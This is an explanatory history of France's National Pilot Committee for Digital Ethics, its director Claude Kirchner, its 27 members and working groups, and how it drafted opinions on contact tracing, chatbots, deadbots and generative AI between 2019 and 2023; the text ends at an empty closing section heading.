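# France's pilot committee on digital ethics (CNPEN): its members, its director Claude Kirchner and how it worked

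## How the committee was created and why Claude Kirchner led it, 2009–2019

The Comité national pilote d'éthique du numérique (CNPEN), or National Pilot Committee for Digital Ethics, was a French advisory body that gave opinions on the ethics of digital technology, including artificial intelligence (AI). It first met in December 2019, with 27 volunteer members under its director, the computer scientist Claude Kirchner. The Comité consultatif national d'éthique (CCNE), which has advised France on the ethics of the life and health sciences since 1983, hosted it. The government intended the pilot committee as a trial and created a permanent committee, the Comité consultatif national d'éthique du numérique (CCNEN), in May 2024 to replace it.

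The committee's opinions (*avis*) were reports whose recommendations were not binding on ministers, companies or the public. In *Les informaticiens et l'éthique du numérique*, the computer scientist Max Dauchet (2014) described scientific ethics committees in general as independent, consultative bodies that think ahead and raise awareness, on questions put to them by others or chosen themselves. He distinguished them from the operational committees of research institutions, which deal with the professional conduct of individuals and the ethical framing of particular projects.

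### Two studies and a commission for researchers

By 2019 the idea of a national committee on digital ethics was ten years old. It came from two public research organisations, the CNRS (France's national centre for scientific research) and Inria (the national institute for digital science and technology). Each studied the subject at about the same time. Joseph Mariani coordinated the CNRS study and Kirchner coordinated Inria's.

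The CNRS's ethics committee began its study on its own initiative. Mariani (2014) reports in *Pour une éthique de la Recherche en Sciences et Technologies de l'Information* that eight people met ten times over a year and held ten hearings. Half of them were computer scientists, and the others came from philosophy, physics, mathematics and law. They found that digital technologies spread quickly and widely before anyone had thought enough about the consequences, so problems such as spam, voting machines and the exposure of private lives on Facebook were noticed only afterwards. They proposed considering the consequences while the research was still under way. The first of their eight recommendations was a national ethics committee, shared by the public bodies doing digital research, with members from the humanities, the social sciences and industry. According to Mariani, Kirchner's study reached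 similar conclusions.

The CNRS work dates from 2009 and both reports were published in 2010, although later accounts disagree on the dates. Mariani dated the joint presentation of the reports to 11 January 2010, and the other evidence favours him. Allistene's *Premier bilan 2010/2011* (2011) lists both reports as publications of 2010. Dauchet, writing in 2022, had the studies starting in 2010, but he had earlier dated the CNRS survey to late 2009. Kirchner (2020), in *The French National Pilot Committee for Digital Ethics*, a set of slides for a European forum of ethics councils, put the presentation in January 2009. This is most likely a slip of one year, since the CNRS group had nothing to present until months later.

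The heads of the CNRS and Inria agreed to set up a joint commission. They placed it within Allistene, an alliance founded in December 2009 to coordinate French public research in digital science. The commission, called the CERNA, was not set up until late 2012. Dauchet, its first president, counted 19 members, about half technologists and half from law, philosophy and the social sciences, with one seat for the CCNE and one for the CNIL, the French data protection authority. Kirchner was a member from its early days. The CERNA's first subjects were robotics, the use of personal and other data in research, and the changing notion of anonymity.

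The CERNA's remit covered research but not the uses of digital technology, which were considered too vast a field. Dauchet said, for example, that the commission would not consider whether Facebook was a good thing or how people ought to use it. In *Pour une éthique du numérique* (2022), edited by Germain, Kirchner and Tessier, he recalled that the commission had copied its mission from the CCNE's and at first struggled to produce opinions, because its subjects were less clearly defined and had a smaller audience than they do now. Its public study days were more successful. About a dozen of them drew around a thousand people, who increasingly came from companies, public administration, associations and the press. Dauchet wrote that laboratory inventions reached daily life so quickly that the commission could not confine itself to research.

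Legitimacy was also a concern. Dauchet had warned in 2014 that if only computer scientists gave opinions on the ethics of big data, the public would rightly suspect them of wanting to be its "high priests". The CERNA's membership was mixed, but research organisations had created it and it addressed researchers. The public would have less reason to suspect a committee that worked alongside the CCNE at the Prime Minister's request.

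### The Prime Minister's request

The political opening came in 2018, when the mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani delivered his report on a national strategy for AI and, in September, the CCNE issued its Opinion 129, which had a part on digital technology. Le Quotidien du Médecin, a newspaper for doctors, reported that both Villani and the CCNE had recommended a digital ethics committee. The CCNE's recommendation was an offer to help set up a committee that would specialise in digital questions as a whole, well beyond health.

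Kirchner was closely connected to this proposal. He had joined the CCNE in 2017, and at a hearing of the Assemblée nationale in 2018 a speaker named him in connection with the CCNE's working group on AI and robotics. The group's conclusions supplied much of the digital part of Opinion 129. The CCNE's president, Jean-François Delfraissy, was also receptive. When he took office in January 2017, he brought people with digital expertise into the CCNE and put the subject on the programme of the national consultation on bioethics. Dauchet described Delfraissy's welcome of the CERNA's people in 2018 as decisive.

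In a letter of 15 July 2019, Prime Minister Édouard Philippe asked Delfraissy to set up a pilot committee. Delfraissy did so with help from French researchers and, as he wrote in his foreword to the 2022 book, from Inria in particular. The CCNE announced the committee on 2 December, and the first plenary meeting took place on 4 December. *French Consultative Ethics Committee for health and life sciences creates a Pilot*, by Salmela and Morise, confirms the date of the meeting.

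The mandate appears in that announcement, which the CNPEN's *Synthèse des contributions* (2020) reprints. Philippe wanted first contributions on the ethics of digital technology and AI, and he wanted advice on how to organise the public debate about them. The committee was also to help individuals, companies and public bodies inform themselves and reach decisions. It started with three referrals (*saisines*), which are formal requests for an opinion:

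- On conversational agents, or chatbots, the members had to weigh convenience against respect for the user, and to look at what happens to the data and at the use of such programs to influence people.
- On automated vehicles, the issue was how far the machine and how far the human should control the car, and how manufacturer, insurer and user should share responsibility.
- On AI in medical diagnosis, they had to consider what a human guarantee means when an algorithm proposes the decision, and what a doctor risks by not following its advice.

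The members could add subjects of their own by self-referral (*autosaisine*), as the CCNE does.

Under the 2019 announcement, the pilot committee would report on its activities to Delfraissy in early 2021, and the CCNE would then make recommendations about a possible permanent committee. In February 2020, Kirchner wrote that the pilot committee itself would propose the form of a permanent body in early 2021, yet he also referred to the work of its "next two years". By 2022, Germain, Kirchner and Tessier were describing a permanent committee as the goal rather than a possibility. They wrote that the Prime Minister had set them the aim of prefiguring a national committee similar to the CCNE.

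The pilot committee received its rooms at 66 rue de Bellechasse in Paris and its way of working from the CCNE. For each question, the committee forms a working group to draft an opinion, with outside experts where they are useful, and the full membership meets every month to debate the drafts (CNPEN, 2022). The Public Health Code gives the CCNE its mission of advising on biology, medicine and health, whereas the pilot committee's mission came from a request by the Prime Minister.

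The members also did not assume that the principles of bioethics would transfer as easily as the procedure. Bioethicists have long worked with four principles: doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy and justice. In the 2022 book, the roboticist Raja Chatila examined how far these could apply to digital technology. He argued that digital ethics had drawn heavily on bioethics but remained distinct from it.

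### Kirchner's path to the post of director

Kirchner spent his career at Inria, where he is an emeritus research director. He worked on the logical and semantic foundations of software, which describe in exact mathematical terms what a program means and does. Engineers need such descriptions to build reliable, secure systems, and his work had applications in cybersecurity. He was the first director of Inria's research centre in Bordeaux from 2008 to 2010, according to the CCNEN's *Le Président de la République nomme Claude Kirchner* (2025). He then held a national post at the institute until 2014, in charge of research and its transfer to industry.

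Kirchner also worked on ethics while holding these posts. After coordinating the Inria study, he chaired the institute's operational ethics committee, the COERLE, from its creation in 2012 until 2018. Dauchet had distinguished practical committees like this one from advisory ones, and Kirchner had experience of both before 2019. He succeeded Dauchet as president of the CERNA, serving from 2018 to 2020, and sat on the CCNE from 2017 to 2023.

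Delfraissy's foreword does not explain why Kirchner was chosen, but Kirchner's career makes the choice easy to understand. In December 2019 he was president of the CERNA and a member of the CCNE, the two bodies named in the announcement as sources of members for the new committee. He also came from the institute that had helped Delfraissy assemble it, and he had been arguing for such a committee for about ten years. He was therefore well prepared, but hardly a neutral judge of whether the trial deserved to become permanent. The CCNE's role in assessing the results offered some protection against this, although he was a member there as well.

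Kirchner's title was director (*directeur*), though English texts sometimes call him the chair. He signed the committee's first watch bulletin, a short text on a topical question, as its director in April 2020, and the CCNE used the same word in its English profile of him. The title suited his role because the pilot committee worked under the CCNE's auspices and was to report to the CCNE's president. He has headed the permanent committee since 2025, with the title of president.

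The 2019 announcement made Kirchner head of the committee but did not define his powers. He wrote the preface to the first bulletin, explaining why the committee was taking up the Covid-19 crisis, and presented its work to other countries' ethics councils in November 2020. He was also one of the three editors of the 2022 book. He is listed among the 27 members, so he took part in the committee's work as well as directing it.

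### Kirchner's view of digital ethics

Kirchner's thinking starts from information. In his February 2020 presentation, he wrote that people had taken millennia to recognise that information is as important as matter, energy or life. The slides he showed that November cite Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, for the point that information is distinct from matter and energy. On this view, any entity receives, sends, transforms and stores information. Human beings are "biological information processing systems", though he immediately added that they are not only that. Digital machines also process information, in a uniform representation that can carry text, sound or images.

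From there he reasoned that the two kinds of system not only coexist but also interact, collaborate and combine, with deep and not always good consequences for people. His chapter in the 2022 book, on the coexistence of biological and digital information processing, also moves from coexistence to combination. Germain and colleagues summarise its conclusion as a call to question how humans and digital systems combine and to take care to keep it under control.

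Readers could easily take Kirchner's comparison to mean that people and computers are equal, so his reservation that humans are not only information processors is important. In the same book, Catherine Tessier, one of his co-editors, warned that calling machines "autonomous" and "intelligent" leads to inflated promises. The fact that people and machines both process information shows why they affect each other so much, but it is not enough to decide which effects are good.

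Kirchner also claimed that machines, networks, protocols and software embed choices about values. In the 2020 presentation, which the CNPEN reprints, he asked what these values are, who decided on their order of importance and how engineers put them into practice. A voice assistant that keeps recordings unless the user objects, for example, reflects someone's choice to put convenience ahead of privacy. Kirchner thought that anyone who had a smartphone or dealt with a government office online met such choices daily, so digital ethics concerned everyone, even the "least-connected".

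Kirchner kept ethics apart from law. The two are related but may develop differently and even reach opposite views. Lawmakers make their own political decisions, and an ethics committee informs them by analysing the values at stake in a system and its likely uses. This is also a good argument for non-binding opinions, since they leave the decision to those accountable for it rather than to an unelected committee.

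Kirchner considered speed the peculiar feature of the digital field. He cited the American jurist Lawrence Lessig's phrase "code is law", meaning that the design of software can constrain what people do much as a legal rule does. An application may reach millions or even billions of people, and its technical conventions may become the standard before any legislature debates them. The CNRS group had made a similar complaint about research ten years earlier, but Kirchner addressed it to legislators and regulators. He also accepted that a French committee could not do this work alone, because digital networks cross borders, and he wanted it to cooperate with its counterparts abroad.

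He intended the opinions for the public as much as for the state, to help people understand the issues and make up their own minds. He admitted that it was a challenge to involve everyone concerned in writing the opinions.

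## The 27 members and their working groups

Kirchner's aim of involving everyone concerned depended first on who sat on the committee. According to the 2019 announcement, the committee would have about 30 people from different backgrounds, who together could consider digital technology as a whole. It started with 27 members and listed their names in its 2020 collection of early work.

| Main profession | Members in 2020 | Number |
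|---|---|---|
| Computing and robotics | Gilles Adda, Raja Chatila, Laurence Devillers, Gilles Dowek, Christine Froidevaux, Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, Claude Kirchner, Catherine Tessier, Serena Villata | 9 |
| Law | Theodore Christakis, Christophe Lazaro, Claire Levallois-Barth, Caroline Martin, Célia Zolynski | 5 |
| Business | Karine Dognin-Sauze, David Gruson, Tristan Nitot, Jérôme Perrin | 4 |
| Medicine and medical ethics | Laure Coulombel, Jean-François Delfraissy, Emmanuel Hirsch | 3 |
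| Public life | Valéria Faure-Muntian, Gwendal Le Grand | 2 |
| Philosophy | Alexei Grinbaum | 1 |
| Economics | Augustin Landier | 1 |
| History | Éric Germain | 1 |
| Science outreach | Jeany Jean-Baptiste | 1 |
| **Total** | | **27** |

The table counts each person once, under the main occupation given in the biographies that the CNPEN later put online. Delfraissy has no biography there, but Le Quotidien du Médecin named him among the committee's doctors. People are classed by occupation rather than training, so Perrin, a physicist who was Renault's scientific director, appears under business. The same rule applies to Le Grand, who has a doctorate in computer science but worked for data protection authorities.

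A few members could be placed in a different category. Grinbaum is as much a physicist as a philosopher. Le Quotidien du Médecin called Gruson a specialist in health law, but his biography lists him as director of the health programme at the Jouve group, a company. Dognin-Sauze headed the staff of an institute for company directors. Computing and law would remain the largest categories if any one of them were moved.

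Eleven of the 27 members (41%) were women. They included four of the nine computer scientists and three of the five lawyers, but only one of the four people from business.

### Selection and turnover

The 2019 announcement described the kinds of people Delfraissy wanted but gave no selection criteria, mentioned no open call for candidates and did not say who had proposed each member.

The list suggests that he relied mostly on people already involved in existing bodies. Delfraissy, Kirchner, Coulombel and Martin belonged to the CCNE. Five others (Christakis, Dognin-Sauze, Dowek, Nitot and Zolynski) sat at some point on the Conseil national du numérique, which advises the government on digital policy. Dauchet wrote in the book edited by Germain and colleagues that many CERNA members now sat on the pilot committee. Ganascia, Grinbaum and Tessier had been among the CERNA's early members. People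 with this experience could start quickly, which mattered when the pandemic arrived three months later. The drawback was that few members were new to such committees.

The membership then hardly changed. The CNPEN's opinion on automated vehicles (2021) lists the same 27 people. Its *Ethical Issues of Conversational Agents* (2021), adopted that September, lists 26. Lazaro, a lawyer at the Belgian university UCLouvain, is no longer listed as a member, although the opinion still credits him as a contributor. The same 26 names appear in the CNPEN's *Systèmes d'intelligence artificielle générative* (2023), so nobody had replaced him. When the government created the permanent committee in May 2024, the CCNE (2024) thanked Kirchner and all the members for their commitment.

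This stability let members build on earlier work. It also meant that everyone who wrote the advice on generative AI had been chosen in 2019, three years before ChatGPT's release.

### The members who shaped the work on AI

Raja Chatila is a roboticist and professor at Sorbonne University. He chaired the global initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems at the IEEE, an international engineers' association, and co-chaired the responsible AI group of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental forum. He also belonged to the European expert group on AI. France's education ministry lists among his projects a study of the ethics of decisions made by automated vehicles.

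Laurence Devillers, a professor at Sorbonne University, studies the emotional and social side of spoken interaction between people and machines. She contributed to GPAI's work on the future of employment. She also led a European standardisation group on AI "nudges", which steer people's behaviour without forcing them.

Alexei Grinbaum works on the philosophy of science at the CEA, a public research organisation, mainly on the foundations of quantum theory. He chaired the CEA's operational ethics committee for digital technologies and advised the European Commission as an ethics expert. In the 2022 book, he proposed making sense of unsettling digital objects by placing them in a long cultural history.

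Catherine Tessier, a researcher at the aerospace laboratory ONERA, models ethical reasoning and studies robots described as "autonomous". She was ONERA's officer for research integrity and ethics and sat on the ethics committees of Inria and the defence ministry. UNESCO appointed her to the expert group that prepared its recommendation on the ethics of AI.

Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a third professor at Sorbonne University, specializes in AI and machine learning and also works on computational ethics. He had chaired the ethics committees of the CNRS and of Pôle emploi, the public employment service. He argued in the book that the hard questions arise at the boundary between people and machines.

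These posts gave the committee direct knowledge of the international debate but also made it a less independent check on that debate. For example, the chatbot opinion supports its approach by citing UNESCO's draft recommendation, which Tessier had helped to prepare.

### How diverse the membership was

The committee's members covered many subjects, but 17 of the 27 (63%) came from research and higher education. Fifteen of these worked, or had worked, for French public research bodies and universities. The other two were Landier, who taught finance at the business school HEC, and Lazaro.

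Of the remaining ten, four came from business and four from the state: Martin was a senior administrative judge, Germain worked for the armed forces ministry, Le Grand came from the CNIL and Faure-Muntian sat in parliament. Delfraissy was there as a doctor and head of the CCNE. Jean-Baptiste directed La Casemate, a science centre in Grenoble.

Civil society was the least well represented group. The 2019 announcement had promised members from it, but none of the biographies mentions a post in a trade union, a consumer group or a patients' association. Nitot perhaps came closest, as a "hacktivist" who had co-founded Mozilla Europe, part of the project behind the Firefox browser. Jean-Baptiste's work also brought her into contact with the public. User organisations could speak at hearings, as a federation of transport users did in 2020, but they had no vote.

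In April 2020 the committee said that its members came from universities, companies or civil society. By February 2022 its account of how it worked no longer mentioned civil society, and in the 2023 opinion it referred to the academic, industrial and institutional worlds, which fits the list of members better.

Faure-Muntian was a sitting member of the Assemblée nationale. She served on parliament's office for assessing science and technology and helped to lead an inquiry into digital platforms, so she could tell the rest of the committee what legislators would find useful. But Kirchner wanted ethics kept apart from lawmaking, and she took part in both. In May 2020 she was in the group that recommended a legal framework for contact-tracing apps, advice meant partly for her own parliament. One member in 27 could hardly control the result, but her presence makes it harder to describe the committee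 as outside politics.

### The groups and their leaders

The CNPEN had four working groups in place from January 2020, according to its 2020 collection. Three dealt with the Prime Minister's referrals on chatbots, automated vehicles and medical diagnosis. The fourth was presumably the group on European and international relations, since the collection describes no other from that time. A press release by the CNPEN (2021) gives a slightly earlier start date for the vehicles group, December 2019.

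The chatbot group built on work the CERNA had done until 2019. The vehicle group kept in contact with Anne-Marie Idrac, whom the government had put in charge of its strategy for such vehicles. The diagnosis group worked with the CCNE. The international group followed thinking in other countries, arranged exchanges with their committees and prepared the reply to the European Commission's consultation on AI.

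The committee added a fifth group on 24 March 2020, when it decided on its own initiative to examine the digital side of the Covid-19 crisis. The group's membership varied by subject. Sixteen members worked on the first watch bulletin, and 21 on the opinion on contact tracing that two ministers had requested. Seven members worked with four people from the CCNE on telemedicine.

Each text had two or three rapporteurs, who led the work on it. The annexes give these line-ups:

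| Text | Rapporteurs | Other committee members in the group | From outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Covid-19 bulletin, April 2020 | Froidevaux, Tessier | 14 members | Emmanuel Didier (CCNE) |
| Contact tracing, May 2020 | Froidevaux, Tessier | 19 members | Didier |
| Disinformation, July 2020 | Didier, Villata, Zolynski | 9 members | Didier |
| Telemedicine, July 2020 | Chatila, Coulombel, Froidevaux | Devillers, Dognin-Sauze, Gruson, Kirchner | Mounira Amor-Guéret, Claude Delpuech, Anne Pellé, Francis Puech (CCNE) |
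| Automated vehicles, May 2021 | Chatila, Tessier | Grinbaum, Levallois-Barth, Martin, Perrin | Guillaume Travers, then Jérémy Diez (ecological transition ministry); Julien Chiaroni (state investment office) |
| Chatbots, September 2021 | Devillers, Grinbaum | Adda, Chatila, Martin, Villata, Zolynski | Félicien Vallet (CNIL) |
| Generative AI, June 2023 | Chatila, Devillers, Grinbaum | Kirchner, Martin, Perrin, Tessier | None listed |

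The table leaves out committee members listed only as contributors in the later opinions. Didier, a sociologist, was one of the three rapporteurs on disinformation but was not a member of the pilot committee.

Computer scientists made up a third of the committee but held 12 of the 17 rapporteur posts in the table, and every text had at least one of them among its rapporteurs. Nobody from business led a group. Women held 11 of the 17 posts, well above their share of the membership.

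The work was also unevenly spread. Chatila and Grinbaum served in six of the seven groups, while Delfraissy, Hirsch, Landier and Le Grand are not listed in any. Some of them may have worked on medical diagnosis or international relations, which the table does not cover. Still, the committee's only economist is not listed in the groups on chatbots, vehicles or generative AI, all of which raise economic questions. He could comment on the drafts in the plenary, but only after others had chosen the questions.

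### Members with an interest in the subject

Perrin worked on the vehicle opinion while he was Renault's scientific director, and the group heard Anne Guillaume, a road safety expert from the same company. The opinion lists the invited members' employers but not Perrin's, so a reader would have to look up his biography to learn of the connection. The group also heard Renault's competitor PSA and several transport operators, but only Renault had an employee among the group's members.

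The state was in a similar position. Travers and Diez, who held the same seat in succession, came from the ministry's transport directorate, and the group heard another official from that directorate. Chiaroni ran a government programme to make AI safer and easier to certify. These people knew the subject well, and their employers had a stake in the policy under discussion. The opinion still examined whether the usual arguments for automation, such as road safety and environmental benefit, were convincing.

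Kirchner, Dowek and Tessier, who all belonged to the group on contact tracing, had ties to Inria, which was leading the development of StopCovid, the French tracing app. Kirchner was an emeritus researcher there, Dowek worked there, and Tessier, one of the group's two rapporteurs, sat on Inria's ethics committee. The group also heard Inria's chief executive, Bruno Sportisse. It recommended an audit by trusted third parties and an assessment of the tools' effectiveness by an independent body. These safeguards applied to Inria's app as much as to any other, which counts against the suspicion that the group protected it.

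The disinformation group kept more distance in a comparable case. It heard from four people at the French search engine Qwant, where Nitot held senior posts, but Nitot was not in the group.

### The staff

Members wrote the opinions with help from a few staff. Camille Darche was the drafter for the contact-tracing opinion and secretary of the chatbot group, and Anaëlle Martin was the drafter for the opinion on generative AI. Neither was a committee member. Darche observed several groups at work and described them in a chapter of the 2022 book. She found that they repeatedly discussed whether the point at issue was an ethical one at all.

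## How an opinion was prepared, from referral to vote, 2020–2023

The pilot committee took anything from two weeks to more than two years to prepare an opinion.

The committee started work from a written text, whether a question was referred to it or it chose the question itself. The terms of that text could still change. In 2020, for example, the CNPEN reported that the referral on AI in medical diagnosis had become more precise since the Prime Minister first made it.

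While drafting, the working group questioned experts, companies and public bodies in hearings (*auditions*) and usually named them in an annex. It could also consult the public. In a one-page description of its procedure, the CNPEN mentions doing this through public events about an opinion and through calls for contributions, in which anyone may answer a published questionnaire in writing.

The monthly plenary debated drafts while the groups were still working on them, so members outside a group could object before the final vote. Germain and colleagues recalled that after the first meeting, in December 2019, the pandemic kept members from meeting in person again for many months. Once the plenary had adopted an opinion, the committee published it with a press release. The committee could also issue a press statement or a watch bulletin instead of an opinion.

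Much of the drafting consisted of deciding what belonged in an opinion, so Darche repeatedly heard the groups ask whether a point was a matter of ethics. Germain and colleagues add that members often had to invent their framework referral by referral.

The finished opinions give some idea of how the groups limited their scope. The chatbot group moved most of the law on consent and personal data into an annex and kept the main text for questions that existing rules did not settle. In the opinion on generative AI, the CNPEN expected a major transformation of jobs but left out the economic issues. A committee responsible for everything digital needed to limit its scope, but it could also use that limit to avoid subjects on which the group had little expertise, such as economics.

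The time available made a large difference to whom the groups could hear:

| Text | Referral or self-referral | Adopted or published | Time taken | People heard | Call for contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Covid-19 bulletin | 24 March 2020 | 7 April 2020 | 14 days | None listed | None |
| Contact tracing | 30 April 2020 | 14 May 2020 | 14 days | 7 | None |
| Chatbots | 15 July 2019 | 15 September 2021 | 26 months | 5 | 96 replies |
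| Generative AI | 20 February 2023 | 30 June 2023 | 130 days | 7 | None recorded |

The figure for chatbots is counted from the Prime Minister's letter, which he sent before the committee existed. The work took 21 months from the first plenary.

### Two weeks at a time: the Covid-19 texts

France went into lockdown on 17 March 2020. Two days later, a working group began following the digital side of the crisis, and the committee made this official with a self-referral on 24 March. The self-referral listed six concerns: unequal access to digital tools, surveillance, weaknesses in the tools themselves, changes in social ties, false information and the conduct of companies. The committee published its first results on 7 April in *Réflexions et points d'alerte sur les enjeux d'éthique du numérique* (2020). The members wrote that ethical reflection normally takes a long time, but that some questions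 could not wait.

The group met the deadline by covering only two subjects in depth, the use of digital tools for mutual aid and the digital tracking of people. It left out migrants, prisoners and solidarity between countries, and wrote that these needed further work. Two more bulletins in July covered disinformation and telemedicine. The first bulletin has no list of people heard. The group took the principles of dignity, fairness, autonomy and solidarity from an opinion that the CCNE had issued on 13 March, and added beneficence, non-maleficence and privacy.

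The committee turned next to contact tracing. On 29 April it published a press statement stressing the importance of a tracing app under national control, after an independent assessment of the app's ethical qualities. The next day the health minister, Olivier Véran, and the junior minister for digital affairs, Cédric O, asked for an opinion on the digital tools for leaving lockdown. The committee replied on 14 May with *Enjeux d’éthique concernant des outils numériques pour le déconfinement* (2020). The committee had therefore supported an app in principle before the ministers asked for its view. The opinion was more guarded, and one of its recommendations begins "if a tracing app is deployed".

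The group needed only two weeks, largely because it had already done much of the work. Several of the opinion's 25 recommendations develop points from the April bulletin: free and informed consent, automatic deactivation when the legal period ends, deletion of the data of people who withdraw, and outside audits.

The group heard seven people:

- Franck Chauvin, president of the national public health council and a member of the government's Covid-19 scientific council
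- three representatives of a federation of transport users
- Luciano Floridi, an Oxford professor who was advising on the ethics of the British tracing app
- Hélène Gebel, who coordinated France's regional ethics centres
- Bruno Sportisse, the head of Inria

This was a reasonable range for a fortnight's work, but the group heard no civil liberties organisation. It also heard nobody from the teams behind the decentralised system that Germany and Switzerland were about to adopt, in which phones, rather than a central server, check for contacts. The group did explain both designs in an annex, with their advantages and risks.

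There was no time to consult the public either. The committee instead recommended a public debate on the tools and a monitoring body that would include members of parliament and representatives of civil society. Lockdown had already ended on 11 May, and the law providing for the tracing teams' databases was dated the same day. The committee's advice therefore came after the main decision on the databases, but while the app was still in preparation.

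In his November 2020 presentation, Kirchner described seven months of "huge and dense work" by volunteers under strong time constraints and summed up the results as "Good impacts but can (should!) be better". He did not specify in the slides which impacts he meant. He then listed subjects the committee had not yet examined, including security, justice, work and learning.

### Work shared with the CCNE

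The third Covid-19 bulletin, on telemedicine, was an early test of joint work with the CCNE, which also dealt with health questions. The joint group heard doctors, civil servants, the World Health Organization, Quebec's ethics commission and a patient representative, the vice-president of the French diabetics' federation. The pilot committee's plenary approved the bulletin on 8 July 2020, by 14 votes with 2 abstentions, and the committee published it on 21 July.

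The two committees later adopted two full joint opinions, one on AI in medical diagnosis on 23 November 2022 and one on health data platforms on 28 February 2023. The diagnosis opinion answered the last of the Prime Minister's three original referrals, three years and four months after his letter.

### The chatbot opinion

The chatbot group had more time and used some of it to consult the public. It began with three hearings between February and May 2020. It heard Pierre Philip, a professor of medicine in Bordeaux, then Julia Velkovska, a sociologist who also worked at the telecoms company Orange, and finally three people from the recruitment technology company Easyrecrue.

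In July 2020 the committee published a call for contributions, *Les enjeux éthiques des agents conversationnels*, in French and English, and circulated it among academics and companies in France and abroad. The questionnaire had 20 topics, 13 on the use of chatbots and 7 on their design. Each began with an explanation, usually with an example, and ended with space for free comments. The questions included whether it is wrong to insult a chatbot, whether a chatbot may lie as a doctor sometimes does to protect a patient, and whether it should suggest one pizzeria or several to someone ordering a pizza. Respondents could answer as many questions as they liked, by email.

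The announced closing date was 31 October 2020, but the committee counted replies that arrived between July 2020 and January 2021, so it evidently accepted late replies for up to three months after that date. It received 96 replies from individuals and groups. It had promised not to name contributors without their explicit consent, and only its staff and the working group could handle their personal data.

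In an appendix on its working method, the CNPEN says it chose not to analyse the replies statistically. The group studied them all in three working sessions and used them to stimulate its own discussion. This was sensible because the 96 replies came from people who had chosen to take part, so they could provide arguments and examples but not show how common an opinion was.

In the section on insults, for example, some contributors saw nothing immoral in insulting a chatbot, which they considered no different from a car or a refrigerator. Others thought the insult degraded the person who uttered it. The group found a basic truth in the second view, since people cannot entirely separate language from its human and social side. It recommended that manufacturers plan how a chatbot responds to insults, and that the chatbot neither return them nor report the user to an authority.

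### Whom the consultation reached

The committee wanted to inform all citizens as well as collect ideas, but most of the people it reached were professionals. Many contributors came from universities, especially law and computer science. Others developed chatbots or worked in telecoms, banking, data analysis or consulting, and most of the rest came from health, justice or digital regulation. The form had a box for consumer associations, but the committee's description of the contributors does not mention any. The questionnaire's length and its questions about training data and evaluation metrics probably discouraged chatbot users with no professional interest in the technology.

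The CNPEN acknowledged that the replies were not representative, but reported wide agreement on transparency and respect for the user's autonomy. It also reported that developers thought some errors were inevitable, while users saw them as design failures. It gave no counts, so readers cannot check how wide the agreement was or how many users replied. The consultation had one unplanned benefit, as teachers used the questionnaire in their courses and companies used it to start staff discussions.

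### From divided replies to a recommendation: chatbots that imitate the dead

The tenth topic in the questionnaire was chatbots that imitate dead people, which the committee called "deadbots". The committee gave the example of an American journalist who had built a "dadbot" from his memories of his father. It asked whether such a program was an acceptable way to preserve a person's memory or manner of speaking, whether it violated human dignity, and how it might change the idea of death.

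The replies were sharply divided. Some contributors were fascinated and saw a way to "cheat" death. Others wanted to ban generating new speech in a dead person's name because they thought it undermined human dignity.

The group first asked what was new about the technique, rather than simply choosing a side. Photographs and recordings already preserve the dead, and literature has included conversations with them since Homer. The group answered that a deadbot can produce sentences the person never spoke. The person could have said them, but nobody can be sure, and they may still affect the listener deeply.

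The group then considered consent. The dead cannot withdraw it, and heirs cannot straightforwardly give it for them, because French law does not treat personal data as something people can pass on. The group also considered that users may give in to the illusion even when they know the program is a machine, and that this could harm the mourning process. It concluded that society could either ban deadbots or regulate them.

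The committee then made two recommendations. The first was that lawmakers should adopt specific rules only after extensive ethical reflection across society. The second was that developers should respect the dignity of the dead and protect users' mental health, and that rules should cover consent, data, vocabulary, the chatbot's name and how long it may operate. A Japanese project described in the opinion may have influenced the last item. It was a robot that wore a dead person's face and was designed to work for only 49 days, the traditional period of mourning.

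The committee treated the disagreement among contributors as a reason for a public debate. This was fair to both sides, since 96 replies could hardly settle the matter. However, the committee set no date and named nobody to organise it. Its second recommendation also assumed that developers would go on building deadbots, so the opinion gave less to those who wanted a ban than to those who did not.

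### What the unanimous vote leaves out

The members present at the plenary unanimously adopted the chatbot opinion on 15 September 2021. The committee published it on 9 November with a press release, *Agents conversationnels* (2021). The opinion contained 13 recommendations, 10 design principles and 11 research questions.

The committee did not record how many members were present for the unanimous vote in September 2021. In the telemedicine vote, 16 of the 27 members voted or abstained. If attendance was similar at the September 2021 vote, about ten members took no part. There is also no record of any earlier disagreement, since the four annexes contain no dissenting statement and no account of the plenary debates.

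Unanimity was also easier to reach because the group left many questions to case-by-case assessment, and because members could vote for a public debate on deadbots whether they wanted to ban or allow them. The vote is good evidence that those present could accept the text, but it doesn't show much about how strongly they supported each recommendation.

The consultations also became dated during the long preparation. The group held its last recorded hearing on 15 May 2020, and the questionnaire described chatbots that learn from data as still rare among commercial products. By the time of the vote, the opinion had to cover much larger language models, including several that had appeared in 2021. The members knew the field well enough to update the text themselves, but they had not asked the public or the people they heard about these models. They expected further change and called for the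 reflection to continue over the next three to five years.

### Generative AI in four months

The next request came 17 months later, on 20 February 2023, when Jean-Noël Barrot, the minister responsible for digital affairs, asked the committee to examine generative AI. ChatGPT had been released three months earlier. The plenary adopted Opinion 7 on 30 June, and the committee published it on 5 July. In its press release, the CNPEN described this as "record time", although it had completed the contact-tracing opinion in two weeks.

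As in 2020, the group could build on earlier work. Two of its three rapporteurs had led the chatbot opinion, and the press release presented the new text as a continuation of that opinion. The first recommendation to designers, to analyse every technical choice that might cause ethical tension, closely follows the first design principle of 2021.

The CNPEN lists seven people it heard. Four held public posts: the national coordinator for AI, an official at the economy ministry, the ambassador for digital affairs and a director of GENCI, which provides supercomputers to French researchers. Two others worked for Google, and the seventh was Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models.

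The committee heard more people than it had for the chatbot opinion, but there is no sign that it held a public consultation to balance these hearings. It made recommendations on education and copyright without hearing a teacher or an author. It also heard nobody from OpenAI, although it attributed the company's public release of ChatGPT to its leaders' ambition and the chance to improve the system with users' help.

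The text shows a few signs of haste. Four of the recommendation numbers in the press release differ from those in the opinion. The proposed legal duty to add a watermark, a hidden code that identifies machine-made content, is G10 in one and G4 in the other. The group probably renumbered its recommendations late in the process. The committee recorded that the plenary had adopted the opinion but did not give a vote count or indicate that the vote was unanimous.

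The committee hurried because it wanted to contribute to the debate on the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI. The European Parliament had voted on its version in June 2023, and negotiators hoped to agree on a final text by the end of the year. If the committee had worked at the pace of the chatbot opinion, it would have replied to Barrot in April 2025.

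## From pilot to permanent committee, 2022–2026

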